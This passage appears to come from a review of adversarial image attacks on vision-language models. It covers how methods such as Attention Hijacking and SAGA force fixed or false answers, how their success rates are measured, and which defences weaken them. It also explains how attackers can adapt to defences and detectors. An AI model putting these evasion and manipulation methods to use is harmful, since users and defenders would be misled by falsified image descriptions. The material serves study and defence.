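The two averages are the attention per image token and per question token in layer $l$ and head $h$, as the model produces token $t$. The constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. With the default threshold of $r = 1.5$, the penalty is 1 for a ratio of 0.5, 0.09 for a ratio of 1.2, and zero for ratios above 1.5.

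An image usually has far more tokens than a question, so a ratio of 1.5 would give the image most of the attention shared between them. With 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, the image would get about 95%. The attack applies the penalty to 40% of the heads in every layer and minimises it together with the loss on the reply.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used five fixed replies, such as "Hello, Good morning." They counted a success only if the model's answer matched the reply character for character. The table compares the attack with ordinary PGD at ε = 16:

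| Target model | Attack | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69% | 52% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 93% | 34% | 4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88% | 79% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-VL | PGD | 96% | 83% | 30% |
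| DeepSeek-VL | Attention Hijacking | 98% | 89% | 65% |

Attention Hijacking also optimises each image on three phrasings of the question and gradually shrinks its steps, but its attention penalty contributes more to its success than either. On InternVL-2.5, with one fixed reply, the full attack worked on 99.6% of unrelated questions. Success was 96% with a single phrasing, 75% with a constant step size, and 14% without the attention penalty.

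This is much stronger evidence that attention matters than the SAGA experiments provide, because adding the penalty, with the rest of the attack unchanged, raised success by more than 85 points. The attention pattern matters too. A penalty that pushed the model to attend equally to every image token and not at all to the question worked on only 20% of unrelated questions, possibly because equal attention prevents the model from focusing on the patches that carry the attacker's signal.

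Wang and colleagues also used the attack to make InternVL-2.5 give false answers. They asked whether an object was in the picture, with "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target reply. A judge model rated 95.6% of the answers to new questions wrong at ε = 16, compared with 39.6% for PGD and 22% without an attack. The judge presumably considered the claim that the image was empty, because "no" alone is correct whenever the object is absent.

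A single fixed reply is limited because few sentences are believable answers to many different questions. If someone asks what colour the dog's collar is, "Hello, Good morning" is conspicuous, while an attack that changes the image content the model recognises could produce a false but natural answer. Longer replies are also harder to control exactly. When the reply was a random sequence of words, the attack succeeded less often as the sequence grew from 20 words to 100, especially on unrelated questions.

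The attack is currently of little use against closed models. Images optimised on InternVL-2.5 transferred poorly to the other three models, as did those from the baseline attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that models differ in how their layers and heads distribute attention, so an attention pattern created in one may not appear in another. This fits Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's argument about differences between models. But PGD images were optimised without an attention penalty and also transferred poorly, so differences in attention can't be the only obstacle.

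### Timing the attack to the answer

In SAGA, timing means the order in which the optimisation steps reach different regions. In PA-Attack, it means the stage of the attack, because the attacker recomputes the attention weights after 50 steps. Neither kind of timing corresponds to a position in the answer, because the attacker finishes the image before the target model writes its first word. A region altered at step 1 may affect the last sentence as much as the first.

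Other attacks do aim at particular positions in the answer. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make a model's description drift away from the picture as it goes on. They use attention sinks in the generated text rather than among the image patches. Such a sink can form as the model writes, when one token, often a comma or a full stop, starts to attract a large share of the attention from every token after it.

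The researchers connect these sinks to the way LVLMs learn to describe images. In two training datasets, the first few sentences of a description usually report what is visible, while later ones add summaries, trivial details or speculation. The researchers used CLIP to measure the similarity between the image and each sentence. Similarity fell after the first few sentences in both the training data and the models' own descriptions. It was also lower after a sink token than before it. They propose that the sink acts as an incomplete summary of the image and the question, and that the model then relies on this summary instead of the image itself.

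The attack tries to create such a sink. At each step, an open model describes the current image. The attacker finds the generated token whose hidden vector $h_s$ is most similar to $\bar{h}$, the average vector of the image and question tokens, and updates the image to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sink}} + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; \sigma - \cos(h_s, \bar{h})\big)$$

The first term falls as later tokens attend more to the chosen token. The second makes the chosen token's vector more like the average input, up to a limit $\sigma$. The attack uses no target text, so the attacker doesn't choose which errors the model makes.

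The effects are much smaller than those of Attention Hijacking. GPT-4 judged the descriptions sentence by sentence and found errors in 53% to 63% of the sentences even when the images were unaltered. On the models used to compute the attack, the largest increase was from 58.1% to 64.6%, in MiniGPT-4. In transfer tests, the largest increase was from 53.0% to 63.9%, when Shikra described images optimised on LLaVA-1.5. On GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of words in hallucinated content rose by 3.4 and 5.3 percentage points.

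The attack raised the share of erroneous sentences for all four models at all three perturbation budgets. The average increase was 3.7 points, while random noise left the average unchanged, so the effect appears to be real but small. Noise sometimes did nearly as well. On MiniGPT-4, the best results were increases of 5.2 points for noise, at its smallest level, and 6.5 for the attack, though comparing only the best results can mislead.

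These rates cover the whole description, so they don't show that the extra errors come after the sink. In one illustrated attack, LLaVA-1.5 calls a man eating breakfast "a woman" in the opening words of its description, before the punctuation mark that serves as the sink. The altered image may therefore also make the model misrecognize the picture from the start. Comparing error rates before and after the sink would show how much of the effect depends on position.

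Another approach is to aim at the words about which the model is least certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty from the probabilities $p_t(w)$ of the possible tokens at position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w)\log p_t(w)$$

If a model gives "dog", "cat" and "fox" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09. If it gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10. In the first case, a small change to the image could easily turn "dog" into "fox", and the rest of the description would then probably be about the wrong animal.

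Earlier entropy attacks tried to raise the model's uncertainty at every position. He, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Few Tokens Matter* that about 20% of tokens, those with high entropy, had a disproportionate influence on the rest of the answer. Concentrating the attack on these tokens damaged the answer's meaning about as much as attacking every position, with a substantially smaller budget. A later version of the paper, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), limits the finding to the open models tested.

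Which positions are uncertain depends on the question as well as the image. In a description of the dog photograph, the uncertain word might be the breed, while in an answer about the background it might be the material of the fence. An attack tuned to the uncertain words of one answer may therefore miss those of another, unless the same visual features influence both.

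## How is success measured, and why do reported rates differ so much?

To score an attacked image, researchers need a description of it, something to compare the description with, and a rule for what is close enough. Suppose the target text is "leatherworking tools on a green cutting mat", and the attacker has altered the dog photograph to match it:

1. The target model describes the altered image as "a set of hand tools laid out on grass".
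2. A judge model compares this description with the target text and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, say 0.6.
3. The researchers apply a threshold. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.7.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images that pass the score threshold. Kwak and colleagues use essentially the same judge prompt as Li and colleagues did for M-Attack. Both groups tell the judge to focus on the main subject and ignore small differences in detail. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3 to 0.5 means only the same general theme. With a threshold of 0.3, "a cluttered workbench" might therefore count as a success for the leatherworking tools.

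Average similarity is the mean score over all images, with no threshold. Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average of 0.45 and an ASR of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Four images that all score 0.45 have the same average, but their ASR is 0% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.3.

Average similarity can show when successes are weak. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy with a success threshold of 0.3, VISTA-Proxy succeeded on 60% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and on 57% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. But the average similarity was 0.27 on Claude, compared with 0.51 on Gemini. Even if every failure on Claude had scored 0, the successes would have averaged only 0.45, so many were probably loose matches.

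### Counting keywords

Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate (KMR) to make scoring less subjective. People assign several keywords to each target image, and a language model checks which of them appear in the target model's description, accepting close synonyms. If $m_i$ of the $k_i$ keywords for image $i$ appear, the rate over $n$ images is

$$\text{KMR}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{m_i}{k_i} \ge t\right]$$

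The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual values of $t$ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With three keywords, these require one, two and three matches, respectively.

An image can pass one measure and fail the other. Suppose the keywords for the tools are "leather", "thread" and "mat". The description "a set of hand tools laid out on grass" matches none of them, although the judge gave it 0.6. If the target is instead a child eating cake, with the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake", the description "a child eating soup in a hospital bed" matches two of the three, but a judge might score it 0.4 because the scene is so different.

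The two measures can also rank attacks differently. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on GPT-5, VISTA-Victim had the highest ASR (97%), M-Attack most often matched at least two of three keywords (63%), and FOA-Attack most often matched all three (30%). Kwak and colleagues found closer agreement between the measures. SAGA had the highest keyword rates on three of four models, while FOA-Attack scored slightly higher on the fourth, Llama 4 Maverick.

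X-Transfer does not aim at each image's target text, but it still matched at least one keyword on 18% to 24% of images in Kwak and colleagues' tests on four models. Its ASR on those models was about 1%, and it almost never matched every keyword. Common words probably match by chance, so a rate of 25% when one keyword is enough is weak evidence that an attack reached its target.

### Moving the threshold and changing the judge

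Kwak and colleagues scored the same attacks at four thresholds. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA's success rate ranged from 72% to 19%:

| Threshold | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA | SAGA's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 55% | 72% | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 36% | 35% | 49% | 13 points |
| 0.7 | 23% | 24% | 37% | 13 points |
| 0.8 | 12% | 12% | 19% | 7 points |

SAGA leads at every threshold. As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its lead shrinks from 17 points to 7 but grows from 31% to 58% in relative terms.

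The threshold can also change which target model looks most vulnerable. At 0.3, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-5 and 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 0.8, the rates were 28% and 29%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 70% at 0.3 to 31% at 0.5 and 7% at 0.8.

The judge matters about as much as the threshold. Kwak and colleagues gave the descriptions to two other judges and kept the threshold at 0.5. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

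| Judge | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 20% | 26% |

Replacing gpt-oss-20b with Claude as the judge lowered SAGA's success rate by 23 points, more than raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 did. SAGA still ranked first on all five target models under both new judges, although its lead on Llama 4 Maverick was one point or less. SAGA's ranking above its baselines is therefore much more reliable than any single success rate.

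Judges' scores also seem to cluster at a few values. When Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 1,000 images, its success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at both 0.4 and 0.5, and 39.9% at both 0.6 and 0.7, so no scores can have fallen between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.7. Li and colleagues count scores above 0.3, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count scores of at least 0.3. If many descriptions score exactly 0.3, these two rules could give very different rates.

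### Do people agree with the judge?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against people on 300 descriptions, 100 from each of three commercial models. Three annotators, who did not know the judge's decisions, assessed whether each description matched the target, and their majority vote decided. The annotators accepted 77.7% of the descriptions, the judge accepted 79.3%, and the two agreed on 93.7% of cases.

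Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both accepted most descriptions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e = 0.777 \times 0.793 + 0.223 \times 0.207 \approx 0.662, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.937 - 0.662}{1 - 0.662} \approx 0.81$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.81 is high. Kappa was lower on GPT-5, at 0.64, despite 95% raw agreement. When both sides accept more than 90% of cases, chance alone produces a lot of agreement.

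This is good evidence that a threshold of 0.3 can match what people accept as the target, at least with this judge. It also makes 0.3 look less lenient than the wording of the prompt suggests. However, the annotators answered only yes or no, and they may have been lenient too. The check doesn't carry over to other judges. Gpt-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagree so much at 0.5 that they can't both match the same people at that threshold.

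### What 100 images can establish

Many success rates come from only 100 images. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate varies from sample to sample, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

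Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For VISTA-Victim's 70 successes in 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the numerator is $0.719 \pm 0.092$ and the denominator is 1.038, which gives an interval of 60.4% to 78.1%. With 700 successes in 1,000, the interval would be about 67% to 73%.

FOA-Attack's interval on the same model is 13.3% to 28.9%, so sampling error does not explain VISTA's advantage there. On GPT-5, the intervals for VISTA-Victim's 97% and M-Attack's 96% overlap almost completely.

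These intervals assume that the images are a random sample, which can be a poor assumption. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash and got 88% with their main 100 pairs but 72% with 1,000. The interval around the 88% runs from 80% to 93%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across three attacks and five models, 13 of the 15 rates were lower with 1,000 pairs. The main 100 pairs may be easier than average, although the researchers also regenerated some of the altered images for the larger test.

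The intervals also leave out variation from the judge and the target model. That variation may partly explain why M-Attack-V2's results differ by 18 points between two apparently identical tests on GPT-6 Luna, since Zhao and colleagues query that model with its default random sampling.

### Why the studies disagree

M-Attack succeeded on 35% of images against GPT-5 mini in Kwak and colleagues' tests and on 96% against GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. The threshold for counting an attack as successful explains about a third of this gap. Kwak and colleagues use 0.5, and at 0.3 their rate rises to 54%.

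A gap of 42 points remains. The 96% is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, which ranged from 93% to 98% for M-Attack on GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could explain much of the gap. The two studies nearly agree on a more similar pair of models. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack reached 54% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Kwak and colleagues' tests and 49% on the same model with thinking in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. But none of these studies tested M-Attack on both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so this explanation is a guess.

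The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.8 Flash because two studies tested it. M-Attack's rate was 31% in Kwak and colleagues' tests and 88% in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, a gap of 57 points. The gap shrinks by about 16 points when both studies use 1,000 pairs. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added 17 to 20 points to M-Attack's rate on the four models where Kwak and colleagues tried it, so the lower threshold would probably raise the 31% to about 50%. Together, these two adjustments leave roughly 22 points of the gap unexplained.

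Some of the remaining difference may come from the judges, which were gpt-oss-20b in one study and GPT-6.1 Sol in the other. The text that the judge uses for comparison may also matter. In M-Attack's original procedure, which Zhao and colleagues follow, the target model describes both the altered image and the target image, and the judge compares the two descriptions. Kwak and colleagues compare the target model's description with a caption by Qwen3-VL-8B. Two descriptions by the same model probably share more wording and emphasis, which could raise the score. The attack's target may also have differed, because M-Attack aimed at an image in Zhao and colleagues' tests and possibly at a caption in Kwak and colleagues'.

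FOA-Attack's results on Claude differ for other reasons. It succeeded on 20% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and on 87% against Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Zhao and colleagues'. Both studies used a threshold of 0.3, 100 pairs and target images. M-Attack's success rate rose similarly, from 9% to 85%. The different model is a likely cause, but different surrogates could produce a gap nearly as large. On the older Claude 3.7, Zhao and colleagues' success rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on which two encoders they used as surrogates. Neither study tested both Sonnet versions, so the cause is not established. Even if the newer model is more vulnerable, the reason is unknown, as Anthropic could have changed the vision encoder, its training or the way the service resizes images.

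The evidence for each cause varies considerably:

| Cause | Size of the effect where researchers measured it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 0.3 or 0.5 | 17 to 20 points for M-Attack on four models | Established on identical images |
| Judge | 13 to 23 points for SAGA on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Established on identical descriptions |
| Surrogates | Up to 65 points on Claude 3.7 between pairs of encoders, and 7 to 14 points on GPT-6 models after adding two encoders to M-Attack-V2's set | Established within one study, but its share of the gaps between studies is unknown |
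| Choice of image pairs | 16 points for M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash | The rates differ, but the reason is uncertain |
| Model version | Up to 76 points between two Claude models, in different studies | Likely, but without a direct test |
| Target form and comparison text | Not measured separately | A guess |

These effects aren't additive. A stricter judge will lower the success rate more if many scores lie just above the threshold, and better surrogates can't raise the rate much on a model where an attack already succeeds 98% of the time.

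### How visible is the change?

An attack also has to keep the picture looking normal, and researchers use several measures for this. The simplest are the average absolute change to a pixel value and the root mean square change, which gives large changes more weight. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the root mean square change $r$ on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

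PSNR is calculated from the root mean square change, $r$, so it adds no information about an image once $r$ is known. SAGA's $r$ is about 8.4 units, which gives a PSNR of 29.65 decibels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the original and altered images, and is 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the internal features it produces for each, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. BRISQUE uses only the altered image and scores how far its statistics depart from those of natural photographs.

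Kwak and colleagues found that SAGA did best on all of these measures:

| Measure | Better when | Best baseline | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | Lower | 8.1 units (M-Attack) | 6.9 units |
| Root mean square change | Lower | 9.5 units (M-Attack) | 8.4 units |
| PSNR | Higher | 28.59 dB (M-Attack) | 29.65 dB |
| SSIM | Higher | 0.742 (M-Attack) | 0.782 |
| LPIPS | Lower | 0.228 (M-Attack) | 0.197 |
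| BRISQUE | Lower | 26.71 (FOA-Attack) | 22.51 |

The six results are not independent confirmations, because a smaller perturbation tends to improve most of these measures at once.

The same table in the SAGA paper lists an average change of 0.2026 for X-Transfer on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 52 units, which is impossible under a limit of 16, so either this baseline ran without the shared limit or the figure is wrong. The error would not have helped SAGA's success rates, since X-Transfer almost never succeeded.

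A pixel limit does not guarantee invisibility, because the same change is easier to see in some places than in others. The part of SSIM that compares contrast and pattern shows why:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the original and altered windows, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $c$ is a constant, usually 58.5. If random noise with a standard deviation of 8 is added to a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2, the result is 66.5/130.5, or 0.51. The same noise on a patch of rough grass with a standard deviation of 40 gives 0.98, because the noise is much larger than the sky's own variation but much smaller than the grass's.

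How noticeable the changes are probably also depends on where the viewer looks. SAGA concentrates its early changes where a model's attention is highest, which is often the main object, but whole-image averages weight a dog's face the same as an equal area of background. AdvDiffVLM, an earlier attack that Li and colleagues describe, instead puts its changes in visually unimportant areas to hide them.

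Human tests are more direct. Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one as altered or clean. At ε = 16, people correctly labeled 42% of the altered images and 98% of the clean ones. At ε = 8, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed as clean at the higher limit. But viewers rarely mistook clean images for altered ones, so when they labelled an image as altered, they were right about 95% of the time. At ε = 16, many viewers could clearly see the change in many images. However, they were looking for changes, and someone casually uploading a picture would probably notice fewer.

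Zhao and colleagues' other human test is weaker evidence that the changes are invisible. People picked only about 30% of the M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 images as the most altered, but every image in the test was altered and people had to pick half of them, so the selection rates for the four attacks had to average 50%. The low rates therefore mean that these images looked less altered than those from the other two attacks, not that 70% of them would look unaltered.

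Kwak and colleagues report no test with human viewers. SAGA's average change of 6.9 units lies between M-Attack-V2's averages of about 5.9 units at ε = 8 and about 9.7 units at ε = 16. If visibility depended mainly on average change, people would spot roughly a third of SAGA's images. This estimate is rough because the two attacks put their changes in different places.

### What a comparable report should state

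Two studies can use the same attack, the same limit and the same name for their success rate and still measure different things. To make their results comparable, researchers should report:

- the exact version of each target model, the date of the test, and the settings for reasoning and random sampling, since providers update their models;
- whether each attack matched a text or an image, and which surrogates it used;
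- the prompt for the description and the text that the judge compared it with;
- the judge model, its full prompt, and success rates at several thresholds, including whether a score equal to the threshold counts;
- the number of image pairs, how the researchers chose them, and a confidence interval or paired test;
- the success rate for unaltered images, which shows how often a description matches the target by chance;
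- the perturbation limit, the average change, and ideally a test with human viewers that includes clean images.

Publishing the descriptions that the target models produce would help most of all. Other researchers could then apply their own judge and threshold to the same descriptions, without querying a commercial model that may have changed or disappeared.

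## What weakens these attacks?

Everyday image processing does little to stop these attacks. When Kwak and colleagues compressed SAGA's finished images as JPEG files, its average success on four models fell only from 48% to 46%. A defence called DPS, which asks the model about parts of the image before it answers, halved the rate:

| Treatment | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 40% | 48% |
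| JPEG compression | 38% | 40% | 46% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| DPS | 21% | 22% | 24% |

SAGA kept the highest average in every row, but under DPS its lead over FOA-Attack shrank from about nine points to one or two. Blurring also weakened SAGA more than the other attacks. On Llama 4 Maverick, it lowered SAGA's score from 44% to 32%, below both M-Attack and FOA-Attack. SAGA changes the image less, which may make it more vulnerable when a filter removes part of the perturbation.

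### Smoothing and purification

Smoothing an image removes most of an attack's fine patterns but leaves its broad ones. For example, a simple filter replaces each pixel value with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. If an attack changes five of the nine values by +16 and four by −16, the filtered change is only about 1.8. If it changes all nine by +16, the filtered change is still 16. JPEG compression also discards mainly fine detail, so an attack that survives it probably relies partly on broader shapes.

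Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried more treatments on 50 of VISTA's images, with the lenient success threshold of 0.3:

| Treatment | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG at three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging filter | 62% | 56% |

Added noise and the two smoothing filters clearly weakened the attacks. Compression and resizing had no clear effect, since a difference of a few points is within chance variation for 50 images. The averaging filter also lowered the average similarity on GPT-5 from 0.55 to 0.30, so many of the remaining successes were probably loose matches.

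Diffusion purification goes further. It adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, which tends to restore what natural pictures contain and drop unusual patterns. Zhao and colleagues tested it on M-Attack-V2 at two strengths. The undefended rates below come from a separate test of the same attack:

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
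| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Strong purification nearly eliminated the attack, but Zhao and colleagues note that it comes close to generating a new image. It could alter the small print on a label or a faint mark on an X-ray. None of the three groups reports how well models describe unaltered images after these treatments, so it is unclear how much each defence degrades normal use.

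### Asking about parts of the picture

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, designed DPS to work without retraining the model or seeing inside it. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), which uses DPS as a test, describes the steps:

1. Make three partial copies of the image: a centre crop, a random crop and an adaptive crop.
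2. Ask the model about each crop.
3. Put the three answers into a fixed correction prompt, and ask the model for a final answer about the full image.

Suppose the model describes the altered dog photograph as leatherworking tools, but describes crops of it as "brown fur", "an animal's leg on grass" and "a tool on a lawn". Those answers are a reason to doubt the first description. A simple vote among the crops would be riskier on ordinary pictures, because a crop can leave out whatever the question is about. DPS uses the answers from the crops only as guidance, so the model can keep its original answer.

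It is a little surprising that DPS works against M-Attack and SAGA, since both push individual crops towards the target. Perhaps some crops fail to fool the attacked model even when the full image does, and a single disagreement is enough to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues report that DPS cut average attack success by 76.3% across six datasets and three models. It cut SAGA's success rate by only about half, though the two tests used different attacks and models. A remaining success rate of 24% is less reassuring if an attacker can try many pictures, because five independent attempts at that rate would have a 75% chance of at least one success.

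DPS needs four model calls for each answer instead of one. *VALD* (2026) objects that the extra calls are unnecessary when there is no attack, which is presumably almost always, and that DPS needs a powerful LVLM to reconcile the partial answers. VALD therefore checks the image first and generates answers for several transformed copies only if the image looks suspicious. The paper reports that lightweight LVLMs are enough for this second stage.

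### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks in these tests were not adapted to any defence. Kwak and colleagues also tested versions that used expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average score over randomly transformed copies of the image. With EOT, SAGA succeeded 53% of the time after JPEG compression, 51% after blurring and 37% under DPS. EOT raised FOA-Attack's success rate under DPS from 22% to 34%, but M-Attack's only from 21% to 22%.

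SAGA thus regained about half of the success rate it had lost to DPS. However, with EOT it succeeded 53% of the time after compression, compared with 48% with no defence and no EOT, so EOT seems to improve transfer in general. If SAGA with EOT would also succeed about 53% of the time without a defence, DPS still lowers its success rate by some 16 percentage points. Kwak and colleagues don't report that undefended rate, so it is unclear how much protection remains.

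Testing a defence against an unprepared attacker shows its best case. Even 37% may be too low for an attacker who knows DPS is in use, because EOT prepares an image for random transformations, not for DPS's correction prompt.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied strong random transformations to images before an ordinary LVLM received them. This raised performance under attack from near zero to levels comparable with specially hardened models, with little loss on unaltered images. The same caution applies to this promising result, because the attacker had the model's weights and gradients but didn't know about the transformations.

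### Smaller budgets and more reasoning

Every attack weakens as the perturbation budget (ε) shrinks. M-Attack-V2's success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash was 94% at ε = 16, 69% at ε = 8 and 20% at ε = 4. But the attacker chooses the budget, so this weakness protects a model only when the attacker also has to keep a person from noticing the change to the image. Better attacks also need a smaller budget. On Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2 did better at ε = 4 than AnyAttack did at ε = 16.

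Reasoning offers little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and on 98% against o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on an image while it reasons. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but the pixels there were also altered, and o3's final answer still resembled the target.

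Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception. Extended thinking barely lowered VISTA-Proxy's success rate against it, but cut average similarity to the target from 0.50 to 0.27, so fewer details of the false scene probably appeared in its output.

### Training the vision encoder to resist

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. For each training example, the developer finds the perturbation that does the most damage and then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to answer correctly anyway:

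$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, p,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ is the prompt and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y$. If that probability is 0.9 for the original image, the loss is 0.11. If the worst perturbation lowers it to 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and training adjusts the model to reduce this second loss.

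Most earlier defences of this kind retrain only the vision encoder and put it back into an existing LVLM. The new encoder's vectors have to stay close to CLIP's, or the language model can't use them. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA models around encoders that were already robust, which let the language model adapt to the new vectors.

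Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% over the earlier approach. For scale, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores about 115 for captions of unaltered COCO photographs. Adversarially training the whole LVLM as well added another 1.9 points to caption scores and 4.3% to question-answering accuracy.

The choice of encoder mattered more than that last step. Malik and colleagues first checked whether a simple linear map could convert each robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's. Encoders trained on large collections of images and text kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise new categories under attack, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

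Adversarial training of an LVLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder lowered performance on both altered and unaltered images. A likely reason is that the language model can't correct the encoder's errors. If the altered dog image and a real image of tools produce nearly the same vectors, training the model to answer "dog" for the first will worsen its answer for the second.

Robust encoders usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. An encoder that ignores every change of up to 8 units may also ignore faint but real details, such as low-contrast text. Malik and colleagues find that training on more data reduces this trade-off. They attacked LLaVA using the model's own gradients, which is normally a harder test than a transfer attack. However, their results don't establish how well a hardened commercial model would resist SAGA.

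Using a different kind of encoder from the attacker's surrogate models can also weaken an attack. Zhao and colleagues measured how close altered images came to their targets on DINOv2 encoders, which are trained on images without text. On one DINOv2 model, perturbations made with two other DINOv2 models reached similarities of 0.32 and 0.45, while those made with CLIP models reached only 0.11 to 0.24. This protection lasts only until attackers add a similar encoder to their surrogates. For example, M-Attack-V2 did better on the GPT-6 models once Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and an InternVL model to its surrogates.

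### Detecting an altered image

An attack that shifts a model's attention might be detectable from that shift. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) proposes flagging inputs that draw unusually little attention to the model's standing instructions. This check suits attacks meant to override those instructions, but SAGA changes what the model sees and doesn't obviously need to suppress the instructions.

These attacks don't change attention within the image in one recognizable way either. *Hidden Tail* (2025), which makes a model produce extremely long answers, made the importance map more intense and spread it across the whole picture. *VIP* (2025), which hides a chosen object from the model to protect privacy, moved attention away from that object. SAGA starts by attacking the region with the most attention, which moved attention to the rest of the image.

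A detector also doesn't have the original picture to compare against. Kwak and colleagues could see the hotspot lose attention because they had maps from before and after the attack. The 20% share of attention it kept is probably normal for the top region of many photographs.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that uses a CLIP-style model to compare an image with a collection of general text prompts. It records how closely the image matches each prompt and how stable those matches are when the image changes slightly. A small classifier then decides whether the pattern looks normal. For instance, an altered photograph of a dog might match "tools" strongly but "metal" and "workshop" unusually weakly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on several kinds of attack, including ones adapted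 to evade it, and describe the pattern as a useful complement to other signals.

It is an open question whether attention guidance makes an attack easier to detect. Kwak and colleagues did not test SAGA against a detector. SAGA should be harder than M-Attack to catch with a detector that looks for noise, because its changes are smaller and its image statistics are more natural. But a defender could compute an attention map with the same open model and inspect the most attended regions first. The attacker could respond by using random regions under the same schedule, which lowers the success rate by only about two points.

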